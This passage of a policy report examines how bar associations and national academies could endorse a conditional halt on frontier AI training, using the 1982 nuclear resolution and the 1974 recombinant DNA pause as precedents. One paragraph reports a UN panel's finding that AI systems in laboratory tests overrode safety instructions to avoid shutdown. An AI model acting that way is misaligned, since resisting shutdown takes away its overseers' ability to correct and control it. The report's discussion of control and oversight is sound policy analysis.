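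Legal accountability works best when the harm is limited and the company survives to pay for it. If a model caused $5 trillion of damage and its developer were worth $1 trillion, courts could recover at most a fifth of the loss, so the threat of lawsuits would give the company too little reason to be careful. There would be no lawsuits at all after a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone.

Another gap comes from the law on component parts, which the report says in a footnote would apply to AI. Under this law, the maker of a sound component is not liable when a defect in the larger product hurts someone. Other firms often build frontier models into their own products as components, so a developer could argue that its model worked as intended and that the firm that built the product was at fault. The victim would then have to prove that the model was defective, which is difficult when nobody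 can fully predict what a general-purpose model will do.

The first guideline could support a stronger position. A sponsor could argue that if developers should ensure human control, a company that cannot show it would control its next model should not train it. The original drafters were not thinking of this, and their examples of decisions that need human oversight involve hiring, loans, bail, rental applications and self-driving cars. Still, a new resolution could present a conditional halt as an application of existing policy, which delegates tend to accept more easily than a new principle.

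Lawyers also have a familiar remedy for harm that money cannot repair, the injunction, a judge's order to stop. A halt on AI training would extend that idea from one defendant to an industry. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required anyone seeking a preliminary injunction to show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. Opponents of a halt would argue that forecasts of losing control of AI do not meet that test. This is a good argument against asking a judge for a halt but a weaker one against asking a legislature, since Congress requires a licence for every nuclear reactor without first finding that an accident is likely.

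### What bars have said since 2023

The ABA's later AI policies are narrower. In the ABA Journal article *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance*, the association's lobbying office lists a 2025 call for federal legislation against copying people's voices and likenesses without permission, and a February 2026 policy on protecting students from deepfake abuse. None of the policies it lists deals with the most capable models, catastrophic risk or an international agreement on AI. In August 2025 the ABA's House of Delegates also urged law schools to adopt clear rules on students' use of generative AI.

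The ABA's Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence, which worked from 2023 to 2025, could have addressed frontier AI. But according to So (2025), *American Bar Association's AI Task Force concludes work with new report*, its final report mostly concerned legal practice, courts, law schools and access to justice. The report also warned that people had used AI to threaten elections and spread misinformation.

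State and city bars have likewise concentrated on their members. The New York State Bar Association adopted AI ethics guidelines on 31 October 2026 that cover billing, supervision of vendors and disclosure to courts, according to Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026). Another early step is a New York City Bar Association committee's call for the profession's model rules of conduct to include a national framework for lawyers' use of AI, reported in Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

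Lawyers do vote on treaties and on halting industries. In 2023 the House adopted a resolution on an international protocol against wildlife crime. In February 2026 it adopted one from the Guam Bar Association that urges the federal government to stop leasing the seabed off US territories for mining. It also asks the government to respect the territories' own moratoria and to let no ocean industry proceed without the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous and local communities. The condition for lifting the halt is consent rather than proof of safety. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also requires "strong public buy-in", and lawyers may find that condition easier to defend than a forecast about AI.

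### Getting a resolution to the floor

The House has nearly 600 delegates and meets each winter and summer. About two thirds of them represent state, local and special-focus bars, according to the D.C. Bar, and most of the others come from the ABA's own sections and committees. All these bodies can submit resolutions. The American Bar Association's *Daily Journal* (2026), which records the February 2026 votes, also lists one resolution under the names of two people identified only as ABA members. In the AMA's House, by contrast, a physician who is not a delegate needs a sponsor to submit one.

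As at the AMA, only the "resolved" clauses become policy, but each resolution also comes with a report giving the reasons for it. A form at the end lists which existing policies the resolution affects, what the sponsors will do if it passes, what it will cost, who disagrees and when each co-sponsor voted. For Resolution 604, the five sponsoring bodies voted between 16 November and 20 December 2022 and sent the draft to other parts of the association, including the sections on business law, civil rights and intellectual property. Co-sponsors matter because they bring delegates who already know the text, and because the section most likely to object may ask for changes before the debate begins.

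Since 2021, a resolution has also had to advance one of the ABA's four goals (Johnston, 2022, *2022 Annual Meeting of the ABA House of Delegates*). The goals are to serve members, improve the profession, eliminate bias and advance the rule of law. The sponsors of Resolution 604 relied on the rule-of-law goal, and a resolution on frontier AI would probably have to do the same. Opponents could object that a cap on model training has little to do with the rule of law. Supporters could cite the seabed resolution, which is no more closely connected to lawyers' work.

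The American Bar Association's *Report on the ABA Annual Meeting* (2019) gives 20 November 2019 as the deadline for reports to the February 2020 meeting. If the ABA allowed a similar interval before its next meeting, which begins on 27 January 2027, the deadline passed in early November 2026, before Altman and Brockman published their proposal for limits on superintelligence. Sponsors who wanted to respond to the proposal would have to justify a late report or wait for the summer meeting.

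The California Lawyers Association's board can instruct its 11 delegates to the ABA House of Delegates how to vote on a particular resolution, according to *CLA Delegate and Alternate Delegate Positions to the ABA House of Delegates* (2025). Otherwise, they vote according to conscience. Delegates must tell their colleagues if a job gives them a stake in the outcome, as it would for a lawyer at one of California's AI companies. Persuading the board could secure 11 votes, and in 2022 a resolution failed by a single vote.

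### Consulting opponents

In February 2026 the House changed its rules to require sponsors to consult any known opponents before resubmitting a resolution, though opponents cannot veto it. Opponents of a proposal to limit frontier AI might include lawyers who advise technology companies. The sponsors would hear their best arguments before the debate, but might also come under pressure to accept safety audits instead of a conditional halt.

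Resolution 702, which the House adopted at the same meeting, is an example of how such talks can go. Members of the Crossroads Caucus, an informal group formed in 2022 to bring alternative perspectives into the ABA, wrote a first version but withdrew it after it met opposition. They prepared a second in November 2025. The ABA's diversity centre and civil rights section opposed that too, so the president asked two of her predecessors to mediate. The two sides exchanged drafts for weeks and settled on a text in a three-hour meeting three days before the vote. The resolution supports "free, open and civil discussion and debate" among members and affirms the value of having lawyers with a wide range of views take part in the ABA's leadership and policy.

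The sponsors gave this account in ABA Journal's *A meeting at the crossroads* (2026), and they naturally present the process as a success. Agreement required a text that few lawyers could oppose. A floor amendment clarified that lawyers should respect people who hold different views but need not respect the views themselves. This kind of mediation would suit a resolution on testing or record-keeping, but it would suit a cap less well, because a cap acceptable to both its supporters and the companies' lawyers might not limit much.

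### What an adopted resolution allows

Once the House adopts a policy, the ABA's officers, staff and volunteer leaders may argue for it before legislators and courts (Johnston, 2023, *2023 Midyear Meeting of the ABA House of Delegates*). The sponsors of Resolution 604 planned to send it to members of Congress, state legislators and company executives, and encouraged the ABA to use it in amicus briefs, the arguments that outsiders submit to a court in someone else's case. The ABA has already used its policy on digital copies of people to support the No Fakes Act, a bill that would make distributors of unauthorised copies liable, and one of the bill's Senate sponsors publicised that support.

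The same rule limits what the ABA can do about frontier AI now. If a court were considering a request like Florida's against OpenAI, the ABA could cite Resolution 604 to argue for human control and good records. It would have a much weaker basis for arguing that the training should stop, because its delegates have not voted on that.

### Why a compulsory bar has less freedom

Lawyers who dislike the ABA's politics can leave it, but members of a unified bar must remain members to keep practising. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), the Supreme Court limited how such a bar may spend their dues. Twenty-one California lawyers had sued because the state bar was spending their dues on political causes they opposed, including the Nuclear Freeze campaign.

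The court ruled unanimously that a unified bar may spend compulsory dues on regulating the legal profession and improving the quality of legal services, but not on ideological causes outside those purposes. Chief Justice William Rehnquist admitted that the line would not always be easy to draw, but said it was clear that dues could fund disciplining lawyers and proposing ethics codes and could not fund endorsements of gun control or a nuclear freeze.

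A unified bar that used compulsory dues to campaign for a halt to frontier AI development would be close to the Supreme Court's example in *Keller* of forbidden spending. It could still write rules on lawyers' use of AI, and could probably comment on whether AI systems may give legal advice. Under *Keller*, a bar can also protect objectors by refunding their share of political spending, but later rulings have made relying on refunds legally riskier. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that Texas could not force lawyers to belong to a bar that lobbied on matters unrelated to the profession. In 2023 the same court ruled against Louisiana's bar over activities that included a tweet on the health benefits of walnuts, and a statement on superintelligence would be harder to defend.

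California separated the two functions in 2018, when the state bar's sections became the California Lawyers Association, a voluntary body, and the state bar continued to regulate lawyers. The new association can take positions that the old bar could not safely pay for. Unified bars elsewhere still take part in the ABA. Thomson, for instance, was a delegate of the D.C. Bar, which lawyers in Washington must join, when she presented Resolution 604. A campaigner in a state with a unified bar would do better to work through the ABA, or through a voluntary, separately funded section, than to ask the bar itself for a resolution.

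### What taking positions has cost the ABA

*Keller* does not restrict the ABA, because its membership is voluntary, but the government can still put pressure on it. *ABA Takes Aim at Trump Policies on Law Firms and Immigration* (Brown, 2025) reports that since January 2025 federal agencies have barred their political appointees from attending ABA events, holding office in the association or renewing their memberships. The attorney general cut back the ABA's traditional role in vetting judicial candidates. In April 2025 an executive order threatened the ABA's status as the accreditor of law schools. Most states require a degree from an accredited school to take the bar exam.

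That month the Justice Department also cancelled about $3.2 million in grants that the ABA used to train lawyers for victims of domestic and sexual violence. A federal judge blocked the cancellation in May, after finding strong evidence that the department was retaliating for the association's protected speech. The ABA then sued over the president's executive orders against law firms, arguing that they were meant to scare lawyers away from cases the government disliked. The government replied in August that the ABA had no standing to sue. A few days later the ABA's House of Delegates passed, by voice vote, a resolution against punishing lawyers for the clients they represent.

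The grants are the clearest evidence that speaking out can cost an association money, since a judge examined the motive. The threat to accreditation is more ambiguous, because it concerned the ABA's diversity standard for law schools, which is a rule the ABA enforces and not just an opinion. Sullivan Papain's *Chris DelliCarpini Attends ABA Annual Conference and House of Delegates Meeting* reports that in August 2026, while the Education Department was questioning the ABA's role, the House voted down a proposal to repeal the standard. But in 2025 the House had already reworded its own rule on board seats, replacing seats for women and minorities with seats for members committed to diversity.

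None of these disputes was about AI, and a call for limits on frontier models might not anger the same officials. But the risk extends to any society that depends on the government for grants or an official role, such as the ABA's role in accrediting law schools. An association with neither, such as AAAI, could lose less.

The conflict has also taken up the ABA's attention. Its current president, Barbara Howard, has made voting rights, civil rights and the rule of law her priorities (Robert, 2026, *ABA President Barbara Howard says association will continue to prioritize the defense*). After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the ABA's lobbyists surveyed members to help choose its new legislative priorities (ABA Journal, 2026, *Help set the ABA’s new advocacy agenda in D.C*). Members worried about frontier AI could name it in the survey, but the lobbyists could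 ask Congress only for what the ABA's House of Delegates has approved, which on AI currently means the three guidelines of 2023.

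## National academies: expert reports, joint statements and members' resolutions

The National Academies in Washington are three bodies, the academies of sciences, engineering and medicine, which share an operating arm, the National Research Council. A committee of about fifteen volunteers can write a report that becomes the Academies' official position without a vote of the members. Campaigners for limits on frontier AI would have far fewer people to persuade there than at the ABA, where a house of delegates sets policy, but a committee can answer only the questions that a sponsor has paid it to study.

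### How a consensus study works

A consensus study usually starts when a federal agency asks for advice, sometimes because Congress has told it to. States and foundations sponsor some studies too. The sponsor and the Academies' staff agree on the cost, the duration and a "statement of task", which lists the questions for the study. As the National Academies described the process in 2016, the executive committee of the Research Council's governing board must then approve the task, the work plan and the budget. Under the bylaws in National Academy of Sciences (2024), that committee has seven members, three from the Academy of Sciences and two from each of the other academies.

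The Academies then appoint the study committee, typically ten to twenty unpaid experts, who need not belong to any academy. Staff publish the proposed names for comment, look for conflicts of interest and try to balance opposing views. The committee hears outside speakers in public but deliberates in private. According to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, independent experts must review the report before anyone may release it, even to the sponsor, and the committee does not know their names. Reviewers check the evidence and reasoning, and the National Academies tell them not to judge whether they agree with the findings. A typical study takes one to two years.

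According to a notice at the front of the National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), a consensus report "represents the position of the National Academies on the statement of task". A consensus report that recommended a conditional halt to frontier AI development would therefore count as an institutional endorsement, even without a members' vote.

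A committee's statement of task limits what it can recommend, because reviewers also check that the report does not go beyond it. If an agency asked a committee how to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks, the committee could not recommend a cap on training new models. Campaigners would need a sponsor willing to pay for a study of a broader question, such as whether developers can reliably control models more capable than today's, and what governments should do if they cannot. Even then, a committee that started work in January 2027 would probably not report until 2028.

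### What the US academies have published on advanced AI

The National Academies' web page on artificial intelligence lists more than thirty items from March 2022 to mid-2026, including reports, workshops and interviews, on subjects such as health care, electricity demand, weather forecasting, schools and jobs. None of the titles mentions superintelligence, a pause or a limit on training. Two of the Academies' publications address serious dangers from advanced AI, one biological and one in cybersecurity.

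*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* is a consensus study released in March 2025. The Defense Department commissioned it to meet a requirement in an October 2023 executive order. The committee found that AI tools could already help to design molecules such as toxins but could not design an entirely new virus, mainly because nobody had the data to train them for it. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies watch for new data sets and, if one appears, check for the capability it makes possible. The strategy is conditional, like a halt with triggers, but it would trigger closer monitoring rather than a halt.

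Six months later, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. The researchers had started from a known virus, so their work did not strictly refute the committee, but it made the committee's reassurance less convincing. AIP's *The Week of August 10, 2026* (2026) lists a later Academies event on preparing for novel biological agents made with AI's help.

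For cybersecurity the Academies used a quicker format, the rapid expert consultation, to produce *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026). Bliss, England and Vigna are solely responsible for the text, and a private family fund paid for it. They expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later. They also think capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure them, and that no widely accepted method exists for evaluating what AI can do in a cyberattack. A regulator would need such a method to enforce any cap defined by dangerous capabilities.

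The three authors write that controlled access to advanced models, export controls on hardware and limits on distribution may buy time but are unlikely to last, because the technology spreads around the world. The Academies' news release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), concludes that long-term security will depend more on resilient systems than on restricting access. Opponents of a cap on training could quote this, although it concerns who may use a model that already exists. A cap would act earlier, but if only one country adopted it, the same argument about the technology spreading would apply.

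The National Academies specified in the statement of task that the consultation would contain no formal findings, conclusions, recommendations or policy advice, so it could not have recommended a cap.

### The Royal Society and academies elsewhere

The Royal Society has mostly treated AI as a subject that affects how scientists work. In June 2024 it held a two-day forum on AI in science with the US National Academy of Sciences. The academy's summary, *An inflection point for scientific research*, covers protein structures, weather forecasts, bias and results that other researchers cannot reproduce. The organisers did not intend the forum to produce conclusions or recommendations. The summary describes AI as "ultimately a tool", the view of one of the two camps Field found among AI experts. Three of the speakers came from Google DeepMind. The mathematicians who asked the Royal Society to declare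 an emergency in September 2026 wanted it to treat AI as a danger in itself, a question the forum did not take up.

The academies of the G7 countries also agree on short joint statements each year for the leaders' summit, and in 2024, under Italy's presidency, one dealt with AI and society. The G20 academies made AI one of five themes at their meeting in Brazil the same year. Neither group appears to have asked for a limit on how capable models may become. Every academy has to agree to the wording, so joint statements tend to include only what the most cautious academy will accept.

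The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body that runs more than a hundred research institutes. Its institutes of automation and computing technology helped launch the *Beijing AI Principles* in 2019, which encourage research on the risks of superintelligence and warn against a malicious race. The principles commit those institutes but not the academy. Neither the academy nor the Chinese Academy of Engineering appears to have called for a limit in its own name. Andrew Yao, a member of the Academy of Sciences and a Turing Award winner, has joined Western scientists in calling for red lines on AI, but as an individual.

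### The resolution of 1982

The US academies can respond fastest through a statement by their three presidents. *National Academies Presidents’ Statement on Value of National Science Board* (McNutt, Liu and Dzau, 2026) praises the board that oversees the National Science Foundation in two paragraphs and does not call for any action. Presidents can be bolder, but they speak for institutions whose members hold widely differing views and whose main customer is the government.

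Members of the National Academy of Sciences have themselves been bolder. At their annual meeting on 27 April 1982, they passed a resolution on nuclear war and arms control. Science for Peace's *National Academy Of Sciences Resolution* (1982) reprints the text, which opens with six reasons. One is that nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Another, which scientists were especially qualified to judge, is that "science offers no prospect of effective defense".

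The resolution then called on the president, Congress and their Soviet counterparts to work urgently for an "equitable and verifiable agreement" to limit strategic arms and greatly reduce their number. It also called on them to guard against accidental war, stop nuclear weapons spreading to more countries, avoid military doctrines that treated nuclear explosives as ordinary weapons, and keep to existing agreements, including SALT II, which the United States had signed but not ratified.

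The members' resolution left weapons numbers to negotiators and did not endorse the Nuclear Freeze, so a member who thought a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage could still vote for it. According to the June 1982 report in Physics Today, an "overwhelming majority" of the more than 200 members present voted yes. The Academy had well over a thousand members at the time, so most took no part.

A resolution on AI could follow the same pattern by urging the United States and China to negotiate a verifiable limit on frontier training, without naming a threshold. That would reach the fourth step of endorsement, support for a cap, and avoid the technical dispute over where to set it. The clause about defence would be harder to copy, because AI researchers still disagree about whether better safety methods could keep a superintelligent system under control, whereas physicists in 1982 knew that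 no shield could stop thousands of warheads. Members could more easily agree that nobody has such a method now.

### What followed the vote

According to Science for Peace's *Resolution On Nuclear War And Arms Control* (1982), the Academy of Sciences of the Royal Society of Canada endorsed the text that June, after an appeal from Science for Peace, and informed the prime minister, Pierre Trudeau. Physics Today later reported that the American Physical Society had also endorsed the Academy's statement on nuclear war. In September the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, whose members the Pope appoints from many countries and religions, brought leaders of academies from both sides of the Cold War to Rome, where they issued a joint declaration against nuclear war.

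The vote in Washington probably did not change American policy. Ronald Reagan proposed new arms talks twelve days later, but officials had been preparing them for months and the Freeze campaign was putting far more pressure on the White House. The resolution had a clearer effect on other scientific bodies, which could adopt a text that an eminent academy had already approved.

The Academy's committee on arms control, which dated from 1980, met Soviet scientists twice a year. In 1984 it held a two-day course on arms control for more than 200 Academy members, and the course material became a book, paid for by private foundations. The National Academy of Sciences' *Nuclear Arms Control* (1985) gives the arguments for and against each proposal, including the Freeze, and recommends none. The Academy published this balanced account three years after its members voted in favour of arms reductions,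 so a resolution on AI would not necessarily rule out neutral studies. The meetings with Soviet scientists may be the more useful precedent, because an agreement on AI between the United States and China would need technical experts who trusted each other enough to work out how to check it.

### Whether members could do it again

The bylaws contain no special procedure for resolutions on public policy, but they leave room for such a resolution under "other business", the last item of the annual business session. The session is closed to the public and follows Robert's Rules of Order, a standard guide to running meetings. A quorum is 100 members, so if exactly 100 came and all voted, 51 could pass a resolution. Opponents could move to refer it to a committee, and that motion would also need a simple majority.

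Fifty-one members would have been about two percent of the Academy's 2,380 in 2019, so the objection to a low turnout at the ACM would apply here too. A ballot of the whole membership would be more convincing, but the bylaws provide for one only on amendments to the bylaws. Any twenty members can propose an amendment, and a third of those voting at the annual session can send it to the full membership, with statements for and against. Members used this procedure in 2019 to let the Academy expel people for misconduct. According to The Scientist's *National Academy of Sciences Votes to Change Its Code of Conduct*, 82 percent of the ballots supported the change.

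Campaigners could propose an amendment to extend the full ballot to policy resolutions. If members passed it in 2027, a vote on AI could follow in 2028. Emeritus members and international members, who are foreign scientists elected by the Academy, could not vote.

| Instrument | Who decides the text | Usual time | What it could do about a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus study | An appointed committee, after outside review | One to two years | Recommend one, if the statement of task allows it |
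| Rapid expert consultation | A few named authors | Weeks or months | Describe the options, under terms like those of 2026 |
| Presidents' statement | The three presidents | Days | Support one, with no vote of the members behind it |
| Members' resolution | Members voting at the annual session | One chance a year | Support any limit that a majority accepts |

### Dependence on government money

About 70 percent of the Academies' funding comes from federal grants and contracts, according to Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science* (2026). That income has become much less secure since January 2025. According to Zhang's *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (2026), the Research Council lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Its spending fell from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025. Spending on its own work,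 such as committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14 percent. It used 27 percent less money from the National Science Foundation and 20 percent less from NASA, but 10 percent more from the Department of Energy.

The cuts added to existing financial trouble. Wadman (2025), in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*, reported that the organisation had run deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023. The Academy of Sciences finished 2025 with a small surplus, partly because it collected almost four times as much in members' dues.

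The threat became more direct in July 2026, when President Trump ordered officials to consider suspending or debarring the Academies from federal funding. The order came days after they published a report on how far climate change contributes to individual storms and heatwaves, but his complaint was about a climate chapter in a manual for judges (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*). Debarment requires a formal procedure, and the matter was still open at the end of September (Federal News Network, 2026, *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension*).

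The Academies resisted some of the pressure. Marcia McNutt, then president of the Academy of Sciences, refused to take the climate chapter off their website after the Federal Judicial Center removed it from its own. They also published the report on extreme weather while House Republicans were attacking the committee that wrote it. But one committee member had resigned because she feared the administration would target the panel, and the Academies had removed another on the day an oil industry blog criticised her. Randy Schekman, who chairs a current study, told Zhang that the leadership had "tried to keep a low profile" and that this had done nothing to limit the attacks.

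A study already under way can apparently survive political pressure, so the greater risk for a study of limits on AI is that it never starts. Its supporters could look for a private sponsor, as the arms control committee did in the 1980s. But House Republicans also objected to the climate committee's private sponsors, which they called progressive. They would find it easier to object if a foundation that campaigns on AI risk paid for the AI study, and money from an AI company would look worse. An AI study may not anger the same people, though. In June 2026 the administration itself ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, citing national security, and the company switched them off worldwide until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

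The leadership is enthusiastic about the technology. Mogensen reports in Scientific American that McNutt recommended relying more on AI to "increase the rate of discovery".

### Members who spoke as individuals

On 31 March 2025, about 1,900 members of the three academies published a letter calling on the administration to stop its "wholesale assault on U.S. science". According to Scientific American, they said they were speaking as individuals, and the Academies themselves did not sign. That July, Walter Leal, a California professor, organised a letter to Congress with well over 1,000 signatures from members of the Academy of Sciences alone. One signatory said in *Open Letter from NAS Members to U.S. Senators and Representatives* (2025) that organisers had to manage without the Academy's help because it was "being quite cautious in these times".

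These letters show how many members will sign a blunt political text without their academy's approval. A letter on AI would attract fewer signatures, because members disagree far more about AI than about research budgets. But a members' resolution needs far fewer people. If a tenth as many members as signed Leal's letter came to the annual session to support a limit, they would be a quorum on their own.

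### Judging whether scientists agree

Two international groups already do part of the work of judging whether there is the "broad scientific consensus" that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires.

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and around a hundred experts wrote the editions of January 2025 and February 2026. Their brief is to summarise the evidence without recommending policy. In the 2025 edition they recorded that some experts considered losing control of AI implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

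The UN's panel has 40 members from every region of the world, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control* (Abdulla, 2026) describes its first report, published in July 2026. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would obey instructions, and no reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. It also noted laboratory tests in which AI systems overrode their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. António Guterres, the secretary-general, told governments "do not wait", but the panel, whose mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, did not recommend a halt.

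On this evidence, the condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* is clearly not met. It would be harder to judge later, if some experts thought the problem was solved and others did not. An academy could then provide a procedure for deciding whether agreement was broad enough. The academy would have to specify the exact claim, for instance that developers can reliably shut down and correct any model up to a stated level of capability. It would also have to decide whose opinion counted, what share made a consensus broad, and how often to ask again.

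A consensus study in its usual form would not be enough, because it shows only that its own committee agrees. Suppose one in ten qualified experts thinks the proposition is false. A committee of 15 chosen at random would contain no dissenter about one time in five (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21). Real committees are not chosen at random, and staff who want balance would probably include a sceptic, but a single determined sceptic could then block a conclusion that most of the field accepts.

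A survey would measure opinion better if the academy drew a random sample from a defined group and followed up with people who did not answer. AAAI did not do this in 2025. With 400 replies and 90 percent agreement, such a survey would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. A committee could then examine the dissenters' reasons, because a few people who have a specific, untested failure in mind matter more than a larger number who are generally uneasy.

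Congress has given an academy's judgment legal force. In 1992 it required the Environmental Protection Agency to base its radiation standard for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, on the National Academy of Sciences' advice. The agency limited the standard to 10,000 years, although the Academy's committee had found no scientific basis for that cutoff. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the limit because it departed from the Academy's findings. A law on frontier AI could likewise forbid a regulator to lift a halt until an academy had reported that the condition for lifting it had been met.

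That would put the academy under enormous pressure, since the verdict could release or block trillions of dollars of investment. Companies would fight over who sat on the committee, as politicians fought over the climate panel, and an academy that receives most of its income from one government would struggle to refuse that government. Requiring the American, British and Chinese academies to agree would make it harder for any one government to end the halt early, but it would also let any one academy, including the Chinese academy, which answers to the state, keep the halt in force.

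A halt could also stop researchers from gathering the evidence needed to end it, if they could test control methods only on the models it forbade. Scientific bodies have addressed conditions for resuming work before, in the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA and at the summits on genome editing. For AI, an academy could specify in advance which experiments on permitted models would count as evidence and what results would change its position.

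An academy could do any of this before a halt. It could report now that there is no scientific consensus that anyone can control a superintelligent system. Because the report would describe scientific opinion without recommending a policy, members who oppose a prohibition could accept it, and campaigners could cite it for the factual part of their case.

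## When scientific bodies asked for a halt: recombinant DNA and heritable genome editing

In July 1974 a committee working for the National Academy of Sciences asked biologists worldwide to stop doing two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows they did. That halt ended after seven months, once scientists had agreed on safer ways to work. In December 2015 the Academy and its counterparts in Britain and China called it irresponsible to make babies from genetically edited embryos. Within three years two babies had been born from embryos edited by a Chinese researcher, and the halt on the practice has no foreseeable end.

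### From a conference vote to a pause

Recombinant DNA joins genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people and urged Berg to stop. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Mertz also had misgivings about genetic engineering and told Berg she would not continue. Berg at first thought the danger was slight, but held off on the experiment because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

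By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had put a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, into *E. coli*, where it copied itself and made the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. Boyer described the work that June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small specialist meeting in New Hampshire. Some graduate students there asked the chairs to act, and a majority of those attending voted to tell the presidents of the national academies that they were worried. In their draft letter, Singer and Soll (1973), the two chairs, asked for a study committee that would recommend action "should that seem necessary" and wrote that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous". The version *Science* printed in September had the weaker wording "may prove hazardous", as quoted by Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) in *Asilomar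 Across the Atlantic*.

The vote committed nobody to anything, which probably made it easier to win. The Academy then asked Berg for advice, and he met a small group of colleagues at MIT in April 1974. Their letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg and ten others asked scientists to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

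1. Building new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance, unless nature had already produced them.
2. Linking DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

The signers asked colleagues only to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, and they sought no limits on the rest of molecular biology. The deferral would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. To that end, the signers asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international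 meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

The eleven wrote as a committee of the National Research Council, and its Assembly of Life Sciences endorsed the letter, so the Academy's institutions backed the request, although its members never voted on it. Cohen and Boyer, who were among those with the most to lose from a pause, both signed. The letter is closest to a conditional halt, the fourth step on the five-step scale, but its signers addressed scientists rather than governments and threatened no penalty.

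### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They had four days to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as air locks and laboratories under negative pressure, or biological, using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Researchers at the meeting realised that they could build such bacteria. In the organisers' summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) expected these bacteria to make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

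The organisers' summary sorted experiments into four levels of risk. The effect on the work that the 1974 committee had singled out was as follows:

| Kind of experiment | July 1974 | February 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| New antibiotic resistance | Defer | Go ahead, but with moderate- or high-risk containment if the bacteria cause human disease |
| Toxin genes | Defer | Keep deferring |
| Animal virus DNA in bacteria | Defer | Go ahead with weakened bacteria and moderate-risk containment |
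| DNA from warm-blooded animals in bacteria | Think carefully | Go ahead with weakened bacteria and moderate-risk containment |
| DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | No separate mention | Defer |
| Cultures over 10 litres that could make harmful products | No separate mention | Defer |

The Asilomar conference therefore replaced the pause with a system of permissions and a short list of forbidden work, part of which was new. The NIH turned these rules into detailed guidelines in the summer of 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines gave each experiment a physical containment level from P1 to P4 and a biological one from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria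 to animals. The guidelines included a procedure for changing them, and the NIH relaxed them within a few years as experience suggested that the dangers were small.

### Why the pause held

The National Library of Medicine calls the moratorium "universally observed", although many scientists protested it. It was short and left researchers plenty of other work, and the specialists knew one another. Daniel Nathans, one of the signers, described the recommendations at a workshop in Belgium in May 1974, and David Baltimore did the same at Cold Spring Harbor soon afterwards, so many of the people expected to comply had heard the reasons before the letter appeared.

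Scientists abroad were less comfortable with the moratorium. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, recalled a colleague's suspicion that the Americans had found some interesting results and were using it to keep others out. Berg responded by bringing Europeans into the planning. The Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner joined the organising committee, European governments paid some of the travel costs, and almost a third of those at Asilomar came from outside the United States. Britain had set up its own expert committee, which concluded in January 1975 that containment could control the hazards. An American society that called for limits on frontier AI could similarly involve Chinese scientists in the planning.

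The NIH could also enforce the guidelines, because it funded the great majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw the money. It had no such power over companies. In a March letter, Singer (1977), who had co-chaired the Gordon conference, wanted the guidelines to cover all such research, whoever paid for it. Singer thought this would require a federal law, but Congress never passed one.

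By then there was money to be made from recombinant DNA. Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, four months into the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH guidelines while racing to clone the insulin gene. Genentech, which worked with synthetic DNA that the guidelines barely covered, got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978. Scientists had observed the voluntary pause when almost nobody could profit from ignoring it, but once they could, even rules backed by a funder came under strain.

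### The public at Asilomar

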